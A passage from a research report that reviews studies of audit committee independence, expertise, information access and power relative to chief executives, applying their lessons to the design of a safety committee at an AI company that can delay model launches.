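Chen and colleagues got similar results when they looked at the independence of the audit committee instead of the whole board, and when they measured earnings management and the cost of information differently. Their finding may help explain why the pooled correlations between independence and abnormal accruals are so close to zero. If independence reduces earnings management at only some companies, the average effect across all companies can be small even if the effect at those companies is substantial.

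The same pattern turned up in Thailand. *Regulatory Reforms on Independent Directors and Earnings Management of Listed Firms* examines the effect of a local rule on the proportion of independent directors, using 305 Thai companies from 2007 to 2011. On average, earnings management at the affected companies did not differ significantly from that at the others, but it fell significantly at affected companies where information was easy to obtain. This makes it less likely that Chen's result is due to something specific to the United States after Enron.

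### Directors can change how much outsiders know

This report has so far treated how hard it is to get information about a company as fixed, but directors can demand better reporting, and managers can provide it to attract directors. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) tested whether companies became more open when they had to appoint more independent directors. Of the 1,849 companies in the sample, 453 lacked a majority of independent directors in 2000. By 2004, the average share of independent directors had risen from 40% to 58% at those 453 companies and from 72% to 74% at the others.

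Armstrong and colleagues measured openness mainly through share prices. Dealers buy a share for slightly less than they sell it for, and they widen the gap when they fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. The researchers estimated this extra gap from how prices responded to trades. An 18-point increase in independence, the average at the affected companies, reduced it by about 6%. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and there was weaker evidence that more analysts followed the companies. The companies thus became somewhat more open, but the quality of their accruals, a measure of the accounts themselves, did not change significantly.

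The main measure improved only at companies that complied without shrinking their boards. These companies added two independent directors on average, while those that shrank their boards added one and removed about three insiders or people with ties to the company. New outsiders may have needed more information than existing ones. But companies chose how to comply, so this comparison also has the selection problem.

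Armstrong and colleagues also found that, at companies that complied late, some of the measures improved before the board changed. They suggest that these companies may have had to become more open before anyone would join the board. If so, a candidate for a safety committee has the most bargaining power over information access before accepting the seat.

Some managers seem to have resisted. Forecasts became more precise at companies where few of the independent directors had been appointed during the current chief executive's tenure, but not at companies where most of them had been. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures of openness.

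Armstrong and colleagues split the sample by how hard it was for outsiders to get information about a company, and found only modest support for the idea that the effect is weaker where information is hard to get. The effect on the number of shareholders was larger where information was easy to get, and the same was true, less clearly, of the number of analysts. On the main measure, the estimated improvement was larger where information was hard to get, but the difference was not significant. These results do not contradict Duchin or Chen outright, because a company that outsiders know little about has more room to become open but may still not become open enough for its directors to do their job.

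### What the measures of information cost miss

None of these measures records what directors were told. Analysts work mainly from public information, whereas directors receive confidential papers and can question managers. Armstrong and colleagues defend the use of public information by arguing that managers tend to withhold private facts that would hurt them, while regulators, auditors and analysts can all check a public statement. That is a fair reason to care about public information, but a company could still score well on every public measure while its managers kept one damaging report from the committee.

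Accurate forecasts may mean that a company is easy to understand, but they may also mean that its managers adjusted the profits to match the forecast. In that case, the misleading accounts would cause the company to be counted as one where information is easy to get.

The measures also do not clearly separate secrecy from uncertainty. Duchin and colleagues wanted to measure how much more insiders know than outsiders, but analysts also disagree and make large errors when nobody, including the chief executive, can predict next year's profits. Armstrong's measure combines seven characteristics, including a company's size, age, research spending and share price volatility, which describe risky companies as well as opaque ones.

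An AI company would probably count as hard to understand by several of these standards, since most are young and spend heavily on research. But a board can give its safety committee direct access to test results and to the staff who produced them, whatever the company's age or research budget. The studies can't show how much that access would help, because it couldn't be observed in their data.

### Whole boards and audit committees

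The two rules took effect close together, so it is easy to attribute the results to the wrong one. Duchin and colleagues identified affected companies by their audit committees but measured the change in the whole board. The estimates in the table above therefore measure the effect of board independence and don't separate the committee's effect from that of the other directors. In the draft, they identified affected companies by the board-majority rule instead, and the results were weaker. A 10-percentage-point increase in independence then raised profit by about 2.4% of assets where information was easy to get and lowered it by about 2.0% where it was hard to get. They suggest that the audit committee rule may have mattered more.

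Armstrong and colleagues studied the board-majority rule and examined whether its effect depended on the audit committee. Their estimates imply that when companies had to raise board independence by 20 points, the market measure of hidden information fell by about 6% if the audit committee also had to change, but hardly at all if the committee was already fully independent. This fits the idea that new directors do the most good on the audit committee. Alternatively, companies with insiders on the audit committee may have been the most secretive to begin with and had the most to improve.

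Only Chen and colleagues directly tested whether the audit committee's independence was related to earnings management, so their paper is the most relevant of the three to committee design.

### Were the two groups comparable?

The affected companies had kept insider-dominated boards while many others were moving away from them. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that these companies probably had characteristics that led them to choose such boards. In Armstrong's sample, they were younger, had more volatile shares and were typically about half the size of the others. Their managers and directors owned 20% of the shares on average, compared with 10% at the other companies. Before-and-after comparisons are valid only if these differences would not have affected how the companies developed after 2000, and a young, volatile company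 may well develop differently from an old, stable one.

Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, tested this objection by reexamining Duchin's paper and two others with similar designs. They compared only affected and unaffected companies that resembled each other. In this smaller sample, failing to comply in 2000 no longer predicted a significant change in board independence, so the method could not reliably estimate the effect of independence. They also found that the two groups had been following different trends before the rules were introduced.

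Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas posted a reply to an earlier version of Atanasov and Black's article in November 2015, but the published article kept the criticism. Armstrong and colleagues reported in a 2012 draft of their paper, *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, that they could replicate Duchin's results in a larger sample. This makes it less likely that the results came from a quirk of the original data. The replication doesn't answer Atanasov and Black's criticism, though, because repeating a comparison between unlike companies also repeats its bias.

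The claim that independent directors do harm where information is hard to get therefore has weak support, since it depends mostly on Duchin's paper. There is better evidence that they make little difference there, which Chen and colleagues and the Thai study both found using a different outcome. Atanasov and Black did not reexamine either of those studies, but both could have the same problem with their comparison groups.

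### Other reforms at the same time

Congress and the exchanges made many other changes in these years. Besides the limits on auditors' side work and the executives' certification of the accounts, Armstrong's 2012 draft lists a ban on company loans to executives and regular meetings of outside directors without management. Linck, Netter and Yang studied about 8,000 public companies in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* and found that directors' workload and legal risk rose and board committees met more often.

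Most of these changes applied to both groups, so the subtraction should remove their effects. It fails if a reform mattered more at companies with insider boards. For instance, a private meeting of outside directors probably changes more at a company that has never held one. Armstrong and colleagues conceded in the 2012 draft that such meetings might explain part of their results. That would be good news for a safety committee, because its members could easily meet without management.

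The exchanges exempted companies with a majority owner from the board rule, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still applied to them. Armstrong and colleagues matched 328 of these companies with similar non-exempt ones and found that the market measure of hidden information fell about 7% more at the non-exempt companies. If the other reforms had caused the drop, it should have been about the same in both groups.

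However, independence rose by only 3 points more at the companies without an exemption, which by the paper's main estimate should have produced a difference of about 1%. The rest of the observed difference may be due to chance or to some other way in which companies with a majority owner differ from those without one. The check supports the direction of the main result but doesn't fit well with its size.

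### Small changes, made in different ways

The forced changes were often small. According to Duchin's draft, audit committees were already 85% independent on average in 2000 and reached 95% by 2005, a change of half a seat on a committee of five. These studies therefore provide evidence mainly about replacing one or two people, and little about replacing a captive committee with a truly independent one. Noisy data could also hide any benefit from such a small change.

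Companies also differed widely in how willingly they complied. Di Meo, García Osma and Grande-Herrera (2021), in *Race to board independence*, studied 1,257 companies that had to change and identified two kinds. "Serious" compliers acted in 2001 or 2002 and removed directors who weren't independent. "Label" compliers waited until 2003 or 2004, kept those directors and enlarged the board instead. Financial reporting quality improved at the serious compliers and worsened at the label compliers. Independent directors who gained seats during the rush to comply were also more likely to lose them later.

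This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's finding that openness improved at companies that added directors without shrinking the board. The two papers measure different outcomes, which may explain some of the conflict. Di Meo's categories also reintroduce the selection problem that the rule change was supposed to avoid. The NYSE proposed the majority rule in August 2002 and Nasdaq followed in October, so many of the serious compliers must have acted before the rule was proposed. These companies may have wanted an independent board anyway.

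## When the committee has to resist management

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary years, when nobody had to stop anything. The power to delay a release matters when the committee has bad news that managers would rather not act on. Accounting researchers have studied a few such situations. The most direct example is the going-concern opinion, an auditor's public warning that a company may not survive the coming year.

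### Warnings that a company may fail

A going-concern opinion can hurt the company's share price and credit rating, so managers often press the auditor not to issue one. They have a reasonable argument, because the warning can scare off lenders and customers and help cause the failure it predicts. An auditor who issues one may also lose the client. Wu, Hsu and Haslam (2017), in *Audit committees, non-audit services, and auditor reporting decisions prior to failure*, describe the opinion as the result of a negotiation between the auditor, management and the audit committee.

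In *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, Carcello and Neal (2000) studied companies in financial distress during 1994. The larger the share of affiliated directors (those with ties to the company) on the audit committee, the less likely the auditor was to issue a going-concern opinion.

The obvious explanation is that these committees let management talk the auditor out of the warning. Another possible explanation is that the companies had better prospects than their figures suggested, for instance because an affiliated director was a banker willing to lend more. *Audit Committee Independence and Disclosure* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) found that distressed companies with more affiliated directors on the committee also wrote more optimistically about their own survival. That fits both explanations, since the managers may have been hiding the danger or had good reason for optimism.

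Wu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying only UK non-financial companies that had an audit committee and failed between 1997 and 2010. Only 34% had received a going-concern warning with their last accounts, compared with about half of bankrupt US companies in earlier research. Companies were more likely to have received a warning if more of their committee's members were independent or were financial experts. Better prospects can't easily explain that difference, because every company in the sample failed. But a warning can hasten a failure, so studying only failed companies can still bias the results.

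Other researchers did not find the pattern. Ali, in *Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, repeated Carcello and Neal's test on Malaysian companies in 1998 and found no significant relation. Visvanathan (2021), in *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, used later data than most earlier researchers and found no significant link between going-concern opinions and the committee's accounting expertise or other characteristics. Accounting experts did seem to reduce false alarms (warnings about companies that then survived) in Visvanathan's data, so a good committee doesn't necessarily produce more warnings.

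### Whether the auditor keeps the job

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it and often lies with whoever holds the information. An audit committee may have the formal right to review the accounts while managers decide, in practice, whether the auditor is reappointed. This gives the auditor a reason to soften the report before the committee sees it. The committee then has nothing to overrule, and everyone appears to agree to people outside the company.

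A good test of a committee's real authority is whether it can protect an auditor who issues a warning. If managers can get rid of that auditor, the next one will know that they could be removed for doing the same.

Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied auditor dismissals after the six largest accounting firms issued new going-concern opinions between 1988 and 1999. Committees protected the auditor from dismissal more effectively when they were more independent, had more governance expertise and owned less of the company's stock.

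The result for stock can be right even though Klein found the least earnings management where a large outside shareholder sat on the committee. A shareholder has good reason to want honest accounts in general, but also stands to lose money on the day a particular warning comes out. Safety committee members who own shares in the AI company would face the same conflict when deciding whether to delay a launch.

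A company in distress may also change auditors to save money, so the motive for a dismissal is often unclear. In Visvanathan's later data, the committee's accounting expertise was not significantly related to whether the auditor was dismissed after a warning. By then the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had put the committee in charge of the auditor. The null result could mean that the law now protects auditors at every company, or that expertise never protected them much.

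On a safety committee, the closest equivalent of the auditor is usually the head of the company's own testing team. Management normally sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. A committee that can stop a launch but has no say over that person's employment is in a weaker position to hear bad news than a modern audit committee.

### Powerful chief executives

In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) tested whether a powerful chief executive cancels out the benefit of a good committee. They measured power with an index of ten characteristics of each chief executive, and treated weaknesses in internal controls as a sign of poor monitoring. Every company in the sample had a fully independent audit committee, so differences in formal independence can't explain the results.

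Companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee had fewer control weaknesses when the chief executive had little power. This relationship weakened steadily as the chief executive's power rose, and disappeared once that power was high enough. It weakened more where chief executives profited more from trading in their own company's shares.

Lisic and colleagues report that the chief executive's involvement in choosing directors did not explain the result. If so, chief executives exercise their power partly after the directors have joined. They could do this by withholding information from the directors, which would make power and information access hard to separate.

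A chief executive can also try to keep strong experts off the committee. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, examined 21,039 company-years in the United States from 2006 to 2017. They measured power by the chief executive's position, shareholding, experience, prestige and social ties to the directors who nominate new board members. Companies with a chief executive at the 75th percentile of power were 23% less likely to appoint an accounting expert to the audit committee than companies with one at the 25th percentile. The average chance was 13%, so the difference is about three percentage points.

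Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to have experienced, high-status experts who were socially independent of the chief executive, or to let such experts chair the committee. When the experts were weaker, companies with powerful chief executives and high abnormal accruals were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

Bedford and colleagues looked for signs that good experts avoid domineering bosses and found none. Experts did not leave companies with such bosses more often or demand higher pay to join them, and the pattern was no weaker at companies with better reputations or less risk of lawsuits. These tests are indirect, because nobody can observe the invitations that experts turned down.

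*The Role of CEO Power and Audit Committees in Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) found a positive association between powerful chief executives and the management of cybersecurity risk. A chief executive who wants a safeguard can presumably get it built faster than a committee can. But a safety committee has to be able to delay a launch when the chief executive doesn't want the safeguard.

### Expertise with and without status

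Committee members have some personal power. In *Audit committee financial expertise and earnings management*, Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2014) asked whether experts need high status to restrain managers. The figures below come from the paper's September 2013 draft, which covers 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008.

The study compared each committee with the company's chief executive and chief financial officer on three things: seats on public company boards, seats on private company boards, and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high relative status if its advantage over the two executives was above the median on all three. The measure is crude, but it at least captures whether the directors are likely to see the chief executive as a peer or a superior.

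The main outcome was an accounting irregularity, identified from government enforcement actions alleging intentional misconduct and from settled shareholder lawsuits over the accounts. About 2.8% of company-years had one. Expertise alone had no significant relation to irregularities, but expertise combined with high status did. The draft says high status made an irregularity 0.5 percentage points less likely in the full sample and 1.3 points less likely in a smaller sample of mostly larger companies.

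The 0.5-point figure needs care. Badolato and colleagues got it by adding two estimates, an increase of 2.1 points for high status and a decrease of 2.6 points for high status combined with expertise. They measured expertise as the share of committee members who are experts, so the sum seems to describe a committee made up entirely of experts. The same two estimates give roughly these results for other committees:

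| Share of members who are experts | Effect of high status on the chance of an irregularity |
|---|---|
| None | +2.1 points |
| Half | +0.8 points |
| Four-fifths | about 0 |
| All | −0.5 points |

The average share rose from 49% in 2001 to 60% in 2008. For a typical committee, the estimates suggest that high status did not help and may have been associated with more irregularities. The table is only approximate because the effects in the underlying model are nonlinear. The draft supports the claim that experts do more good when they have status, but it gives little reason to appoint eminent people who aren't experts.

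Two other tests support the idea that status matters in confrontations. The combination of status and expertise had no significant relation to honest accounting errors, which makes sense because correcting an honest mistake rarely requires confronting the chief executive. The chair's status alone also didn't explain the results, so appointing a high-status chair may not be enough.

The effect on irregularities also depended on the type of expertise. It came from people who had supervised financial reporting, such as former chief executives, and the interaction was not significant for accountants or finance specialists. Bilal, Chen and Komal's meta-analysis, by contrast, found that accounting experts had the stronger link to earnings quality. Accountants may be better at judging estimates and former executives better at rejecting them, but neither paper tests this directly.

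Between 2001 and 2008, audit committees gained experts and lost status relative to management. Badolato and colleagues think regulation contributed, because companies had to appoint accountants they would not otherwise have considered. Their draft finds no sign that relative status fell before irregularities began, as it might have if high-status directors avoided companies with dubious managers. Expertise combined with high relative status also went with lower abnormal accruals, as did expertise alone. But *The Impact of Audit Committee's Financial Expertise and Status* found no significant effect of status on accruals in Indonesia.

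A safety committee could face the same trade-off. A machine learning researcher may understand the test results but still find it hard to refuse a famous founder. A retired chief executive may be willing to refuse, but not know which releases to delay.

### Friends of the chief executive

*The audit committee* (Bruynseels and Cardinaels, 2014) examined social ties between audit committee members and the chief executive at US-listed companies from 2004 to 2008, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The sample had about 2,000 companies, and almost 40% of them had such ties, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014).

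Some directors had worked or served on another board with the chief executive, some had attended the same university, and some belonged to the same club or charity. Only shared clubs and charities, which Bruynseels and Cardinaels treat as signs of friendship, were significantly linked to worse oversight. Companies with club or charity ties managed their earnings more and bought less auditing. Their auditors were less likely to issue going-concern opinions or to report weaknesses in internal controls.

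Belonging to the same golf club is an imperfect measure of friendship, since not all members are friends and plenty of friends share no club. Such measurement errors would normally hide a relationship, so finding one is somewhat reassuring. But a company that pays its auditor less and receives fewer warnings could simply be in better shape.

In research on internal controls, Lisic and colleagues treat few weaknesses as a sign that the committee is doing its job, while Bruynseels and Cardinaels treat few reported weaknesses as a sign that it isn't. Both interpretations are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from the number alone. Timing gives Bruynseels and Cardinaels some support, at least for their own sample. According to CPA Practice Advisor, weaknesses at companies with friendship ties were more likely to be disclosed late, and a weakness disclosed late must have existed earlier.

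All these directors met the legal test of independence. A safety committee could likewise consist entirely of legally independent directors who have spent years on the same charity boards as the chief executive. Checking for such ties takes some effort and money. Bruynseels told CPA Practice Advisor that the study's data cost thousands of dollars.

### When the accounts are late

A US company has 60 to 90 days after its financial year ends to file its annual report, depending mainly on its size. If it can't meet the deadline, it must notify the SEC on Form 12b-25 within one business day and explain why. A company that could not have avoided the delay without unreasonable effort or expense gets 15 more days for an annual report, or 5 for a quarterly one. If it still hasn't filed by then, it temporarily loses access to a short form for selling new shares quickly. Its lenders may be able to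 declare a default, and the stock exchange can eventually delist it.

Share prices tend to fall when a company announces that its accounts will be late, because investors suspect that something is wrong with them. Directors who ask for two more weeks to check a number can therefore cost shareholders money even if the number turns out to be right.

Most companies announce their profit in a press release before they file the full report, sometimes before the auditor has finished. An audit committee with doubts can hold back the announcement fairly quietly, but once the profit is public, changing it means an embarrassing correction. Similarly, a safety committee would probably find it easier to delay a launch before the company has promised customers a date.

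Filing dates alone are little evidence of whether a committee used its power. Suppose two companies each file ten days late. At the first, the committee asked the auditor to take another look at a large sale recorded on December 30. At the second, the finance chief resigned in January and nobody can reconcile the bank accounts. A researcher who had only the dates would treat the two delays the same. A committee could also speed up filing by making the company better organized, or slow it down by asking harder questions. Comparing filing speed with committee membership therefore can't show whether independent or expert directors are better at imposing a delay.

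The late-filing notice helps somewhat because the company must state its reasons. If the auditor or another outside expert caused the delay, the company must attach a signed statement from them. But managers write the rest, and they would rather describe a problem as routine. A better sign of care is that a committee member raised a specific question before the deadline, and the answer either changed the accounts or confirmed them. Repeated delays with a different excuse each time look more like disorder.

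Friendship between directors and the chief executive can cause a different kind of delay. In Bruynseels and Cardinaels's study, control weaknesses came out late at companies with such friendships, and the delay suited management. A committee does its job by holding back publication until it has the facts, not by publishing on time and letting the bad news follow months later.

AI companies have no legal deadline for launching a model, so a safety committee can ask for more time without triggering a default or a delisting. The pressure to launch comes from competitors and customers instead. It is also harder to tell whether a delay reflects care or disorder, because a company that is short of computing power or has a buggy product can postpone a launch and say it is being cautious.

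### Power as a fourth condition

Lisic and Badolato provide the best argument for considering a committee's power over management as well as its independence, expertise and information access. In both papers, the benefit of expertise depended on the committee's position relative to management's. The committees in Lisic were also all fully independent. If power were the same thing as independence or expertise, neither result should have appeared.

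However, none of these studies assigned power at random or used a rule change to separate cause from correlation. They also measure different things: the chief executive's strength, the directors' standing, their friendships with the chief executive, and whether the auditor kept the job. Friendship could equally be counted as a lack of independence that the legal definition misses. If powerful chief executives get their way by withholding information, part of their effect should be counted under information access.

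The case for a fourth condition is therefore reasonable, but weaker than one might expect from the number of papers. It is strongest for control over other people's jobs, because there is a clear reason it should matter and Carcello and Neal observed actual dismissals. A safety committee's say in whether the head of testing stays is also much easier to write into a charter than high status or a lack of mutual friends.

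## Interviews and experiments with committee members and auditors

Public records show who sat on an audit committee and whether the company kept its auditor, but not what people said in the meetings. Researchers have therefore interviewed committee members, auditors and finance chiefs, and have asked some of them to decide hypothetical cases. The auditors generally say that US committees improved a great deal after 2002, but that managers still settle most accounting disputes before the committee hears of them and often have the most influence over which firm is hired as auditor.

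### What auditors said before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

For *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (2002), Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 36 auditors about their clients. The interviews took place in 1999 and 2000, as the stock exchanges were tightening their rules. Several auditors said that audit committees were typically ineffective and lacked the power to be a strong check on management.

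*Audit Committees* (Brennan and Kirwan, 2015), a review of 20 mostly interview and survey studies, reports that auditors met committees regularly and told them about significant disagreements with management. But committee members often knew too little about finance to ask more than basic questions, and those questions did little to settle disputes. The auditors described the meetings as sessions where they reported to the committee, with little discussion.

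The same three researchers interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors said committees had become much more active, expert and powerful. The trade publication CFO, which covered an early version of the study, reported that auditors met committees two or three times a year in 2000 and more than six times a year by 2006. But many auditors still saw management as the main influence on hiring and dismissing auditors, and about half said talking to the committee didn't help resolve disputes with management. Cohen and colleagues concluded that some of the changes may have been "more form than substance".

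The two samples are small and contain different people, so part of the improvement could be due to chance. Auditors also have an interest in how they describe events, since one who gave in to a client may prefer to remember that the committee was no help. Their reports of how many meetings took place are more reliable than their impressions of how powerful the committee was.

A newer round of interviews produced much the same complaints. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes interviews with 21 partners at the four largest audit firms, who averaged almost 27 years of experience. The partners found committees more diligent, independent and technically capable than in the past, and talked informally with committee chairs more often. Yet they thought that the chief executive or finance chief often had the most actual influence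 over hiring and firing the auditor, and that auditors usually settled contentious issues with management first, even though Congress had given both jobs to the committee in 2002.

These partners also described a conflict over disclosure. Auditors must now describe the most difficult parts of an audit in their public report, and some committees have pushed them to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. So a committee that supports the auditor on the accounts can still side with management on how much to tell the public.

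### How one company chose its auditor

In *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) followed one company as it invited accounting firms to bid for its audit. A change of audit partner had prompted the search. The law gave the decision to the audit committee, but the bidders concentrated on management and tried to stand out by showing how responsive and committed they would be to the managers. The committee delegated the decision to management, and the company switched firms, so the new auditor owed its appointment to management.

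One company is weak evidence about others, but two other studies also suggest that management influences auditor selection. *What Drives Auditor Selection?* (2014), which surveyed and interviewed committee members, found that they considered management an important source of information about a proposed audit partner's reputation. *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence* (2015), a statistical study, found that management seemed to keep significant influence at companies that chose one of the four largest audit firms, and that better audit committees did not reduce this influence.

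Managers can have a lot of influence without overruling the committee. Tapestry Networks' *The audit tender process* (2024), a summary of discussions among European committee members, describes a process in which the committee has authority but relies on management to draft the invitation to bid and the criteria for judging bids. Whoever drafts the criteria can rule out some candidates before the committee meets them.

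Managers work with the auditor every day, so it is sensible to listen to them. Wright told CFO that this is why committees give weight to their judgment. But a manager who calls an auditor "difficult to work with" may be describing either a disorganized auditor or one who refuses to accept a bad number.

In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) examined what committee members care about when they choose an auditor. The accuracy of the firm's past opinions mattered more than any other measure of audit quality, but how well the auditor communicates "with management and the committee" mattered about as much. Because that wording combines communication with both groups, we can't tell whether members wanted an auditor who would keep them informed or one who would get along with the managers.

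A safety committee that hires outside testers would face the same problem, and could avoid some of it by writing the criteria itself.

### Substantive and ceremonial oversight

Oversight is substantive when it can change what the company does, and ceremonial when members follow the procedure but the outcome would have been the same without them.

The minutes of two audit committee meetings could be identical even if only one committee seriously examined the disputed December 30 sale. At one company, a committee member asks whether the sale belongs in the old year, the finance chief says it does, and the chair moves on. At another, the member has read the contract and talked to the auditor before asking the same question, and the committee won't recommend the accounts until it gets a convincing answer.

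Laura Spira interviewed 21 audit committee participants for a 1999 article and saw the committees' work as mostly ceremonial. Brennan and Kirwan report that she called the members' questions a "performance of questioning", a necessary formality that did not probe very deeply. One finance director told Spira that management tried to control the committee by manipulating the agenda and that the external auditors tried to counteract this.

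Yves Gendron, Jean Bédard and Maurice Gosselin reached a more favorable conclusion in 2004. After 22 interviews at three Canadian companies, they decided that the committees' meetings were "not mere rituals". One committee member described constantly pressing the external auditors, to make it clear that the committee, rather than management, was in charge of the audit. However, Dobija (2013) notes in *Exploring audit committee practices* that these committees generally considered themselves effective, and that interviewees tend to flatter themselves.

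The largest of these interview studies with committee members found both kinds of oversight. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009), in *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, interviewed 42 members of audit committees at US public companies. They asked about six parts of the work:

- deciding whether to join a committee, and whether to stay
- choosing new members
- running meetings
- overseeing the accounts
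- overseeing the internal and external auditors
- other activities

Many members said they tried to monitor the accounts effectively and to avoid serving on ceremonial committees. But the researchers found both substantive and ceremonial behavior in all six areas. Answers varied most with members' accounting expertise and with whether they had joined before or after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

A committee can therefore be ceremonial in some of its work and not in the rest. The same people might question an estimate closely and then approve a new colleague whom the chief executive suggested. Directors are also more believable when they admit to ceremony than when they claim diligence, because few want to tell a researcher that their work is for show. In Corporate Board Member's *Four Strategies To Enhance The Effectiveness Of Your Audit Committee Meetings*, 25 of 27 directors called their fellow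 committee members highly engaged, although more technical topics were less likely to lead to discussion. This should concern a safety committee, since most of its topics are technical.

For a 2011 article, Marie-Soleil Tremblay and Yves Gendron interviewed ten Canadian audit committee members and found that they often resisted the rules that followed Enron or complied only superficially. Brennan and Kirwan mention one real change, that committees no longer made it a priority to negotiate a lower audit fee. Committees increasingly recognized that a cheaper audit might be a worse one.

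A ceremonial committee may still do some good. Spira thought that even passive committees strengthen governance, though Brennan and Kirwan say she contradicts herself to some extent. But a finance director who expects a question about a figure may check it beforehand, even if nobody on the committee would have noticed a mistake.

### Disputes that end before the meeting

Vivien Beattie, Stella Fearnley and Tony Hines surveyed 149 finance directors, 130 audit committee chairs and 219 audit partners of UK listed companies. In *Boundary Spanning and Gatekeeping Roles of UK Audit Committees* (2014) and a companion paper, they found that committees were often only partly involved. According to Brennan and Kirwan's summary, the finance director and the audit partner handled 35% of discussions about financial reporting and 25% of discussions about the audit without the committee.

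Some of this makes sense, because part-time directors can't hear every disagreement. Cohen told CFO that auditors really like to resolve problems with management. Wright accepted that committees shouldn't have to deal with everything, but worried that important matters could be "swept under the rug".

Committee members can take a more favorable view of how few disputes reach them. In a 2006 article based on their Canadian interviews, Gendron and Bédard reported that members were rarely asked to settle a difficult dispute. The members believed that the committee's power forced management and the auditor to agree in private beforehand. If so, an auditor backed by a strong committee can win a dispute without bringing it to a meeting.

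Researchers can't easily tell from interviews whether a quiet committee is powerful or has been bypassed, because its members would see few disputes on the agenda either way. Experiments can make this easier to tell, because researchers can vary the committee while keeping the dispute the same.

Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact on Auditor Judgments of CEO Influence on Audit Committee Independence*, asked audit partners and managers how much of a proposed correction to a company's accounts they would waive. The researchers varied management's incentive to manage earnings and how much the chief executive influenced the audit committee's independence, for example by helping to select its members.

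The auditors waived less of the correction when management had a strong reason to manage earnings. But in those cases, they waived more if the chief executive had more influence over the committee, probably because they expected less support from it and conceded in advance.

This result supports Gendron and Bédard's interpretation, since a committee can apparently affect the accounts without hearing about the dispute. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of the statistical studies of powerful chief executives, because the researchers set the conditions. But the auditors had no real client to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is in practice.

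A committee's credible power to delay a release would work in a similar way. The committee might not even need to vote, because a safety team that expects its support can insist on another week of tests.

When a dispute does reach the committee, its members don't always decide who is right. Zalailah Salleh and Jenny Stewart interviewed 21 people at seven Malaysian companies for a 2012 article. The companies' committees mostly acted as mediators, gathering information and offering advice, and generally did not take sides. For *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation* (2013), Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced directors of US companies. They found that committees' role in disputes varied, partly because directors interpreted the law differently.

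Mediation suits many accounting disputes, because two honest people can disagree about how many customers will fail to pay and settle on a figure in between. It could also suit some disputes about a launch, where the two sides might agree to limit the first release to a few customers. But a safety threshold loses its purpose if the committee treats it as a starting point for negotiation.

### How committee members judge invented disputes

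Todd DeZoort and Steven Salterio gave 68 audit committee members a case in which the auditor and management disagreed about an accounting policy. The auditor argued that the accounts should reflect a transaction's economic substance rather than its legal form. In their 2001 article, *The Effects of Corporate Governance Experience and Financial-Reporting and Audit Knowledge on Audit Committee Members' Judgments*, they report that members supported the auditor more if they had more experience as independent directors or knew more about auditing. Members who were also working as senior managers were more inclined to support management.

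The last finding concerns executives at other companies, whom independence rules mostly allow on audit committees. Such an executive can meet all the rules and still find it easier to imagine being the manager than the auditor. However, DeZoort and Salterio could not assign people's careers at random. Participants all judged the same case, so differences between companies cannot explain the finding, but other differences between the participants might.

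DeZoort, Hermanson and Houston (2003), in *Audit Committee Support for Auditors*, varied the auditor's argument for why an error was large enough to matter. Some committee members read an argument based only on numbers, while others read one that also covered the error's consequences. The second group gave the auditor more support. A safety team might likewise get more support from its committee by explaining what a user could do with a model than by reporting only that the model exceeded a threshold.

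Malik describes several more experiments:

| Researchers | What they found |
|---|---|
| DeZoort and colleagues (2003) | Support for the auditor depended on circumstances, such as whether the correction affected annual or quarterly accounts |
| DeZoort and colleagues (2008), repeating the 2003 study after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Members who were certified public accountants always supported the auditor |
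| Gaynor and colleagues (2006) | Members were less likely to approve extra work by the auditor when the company had to disclose it |
| Hunton and Rose (2008) | Directors with seats on several boards were less willing to accept a restatement |
| Pomeroy (2010) | Members investigated more when the accounting was more aggressive and when they had more accounting experience |

The 2008 result is less reassuring than it looks, because a member who always supports the auditor adds no judgment of their own, and the committee's decisions are then only as good as the auditor's. Gaynor's result suggests that public disclosure can affect a committee's decisions, although members may have been reacting partly to how the extra work would look.

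Participants in these studies did not risk losing a board seat or angering a chief executive they would have to keep working with. Real committees probably support auditors less firmly than the experiments suggest, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the overall level of support. When Hunton and Rose questioned their participants afterwards, they found that directors with several board seats worried that a restatement would harm their reputations. Since these directors worried about this even in an invented case, the worry should be at least as strong in a real one.

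### Private sessions, agendas and reading time

Audit committee members learn much of what they know from conversations outside formal meetings. Stuart Turley and Mahbub Zaman interviewed nine people involved with one UK committee and concluded in 2007 that its most significant effects occurred outside formal structures. They studied only one company, but experienced committee members describe their work in similar terms.

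**Private sessions.** A committee can meet the auditor or a member of staff without other managers in the room. One member told Tapestry Networks (2024) about meeting the external auditor before meeting the finance chief, so that he could challenge the finance chief on items the finance chief would like to "go swiftly through". A member who meets the finance chief first doesn't yet know what to ask. The same member also met the heads of internal audit and compliance and the company's top lawyer.

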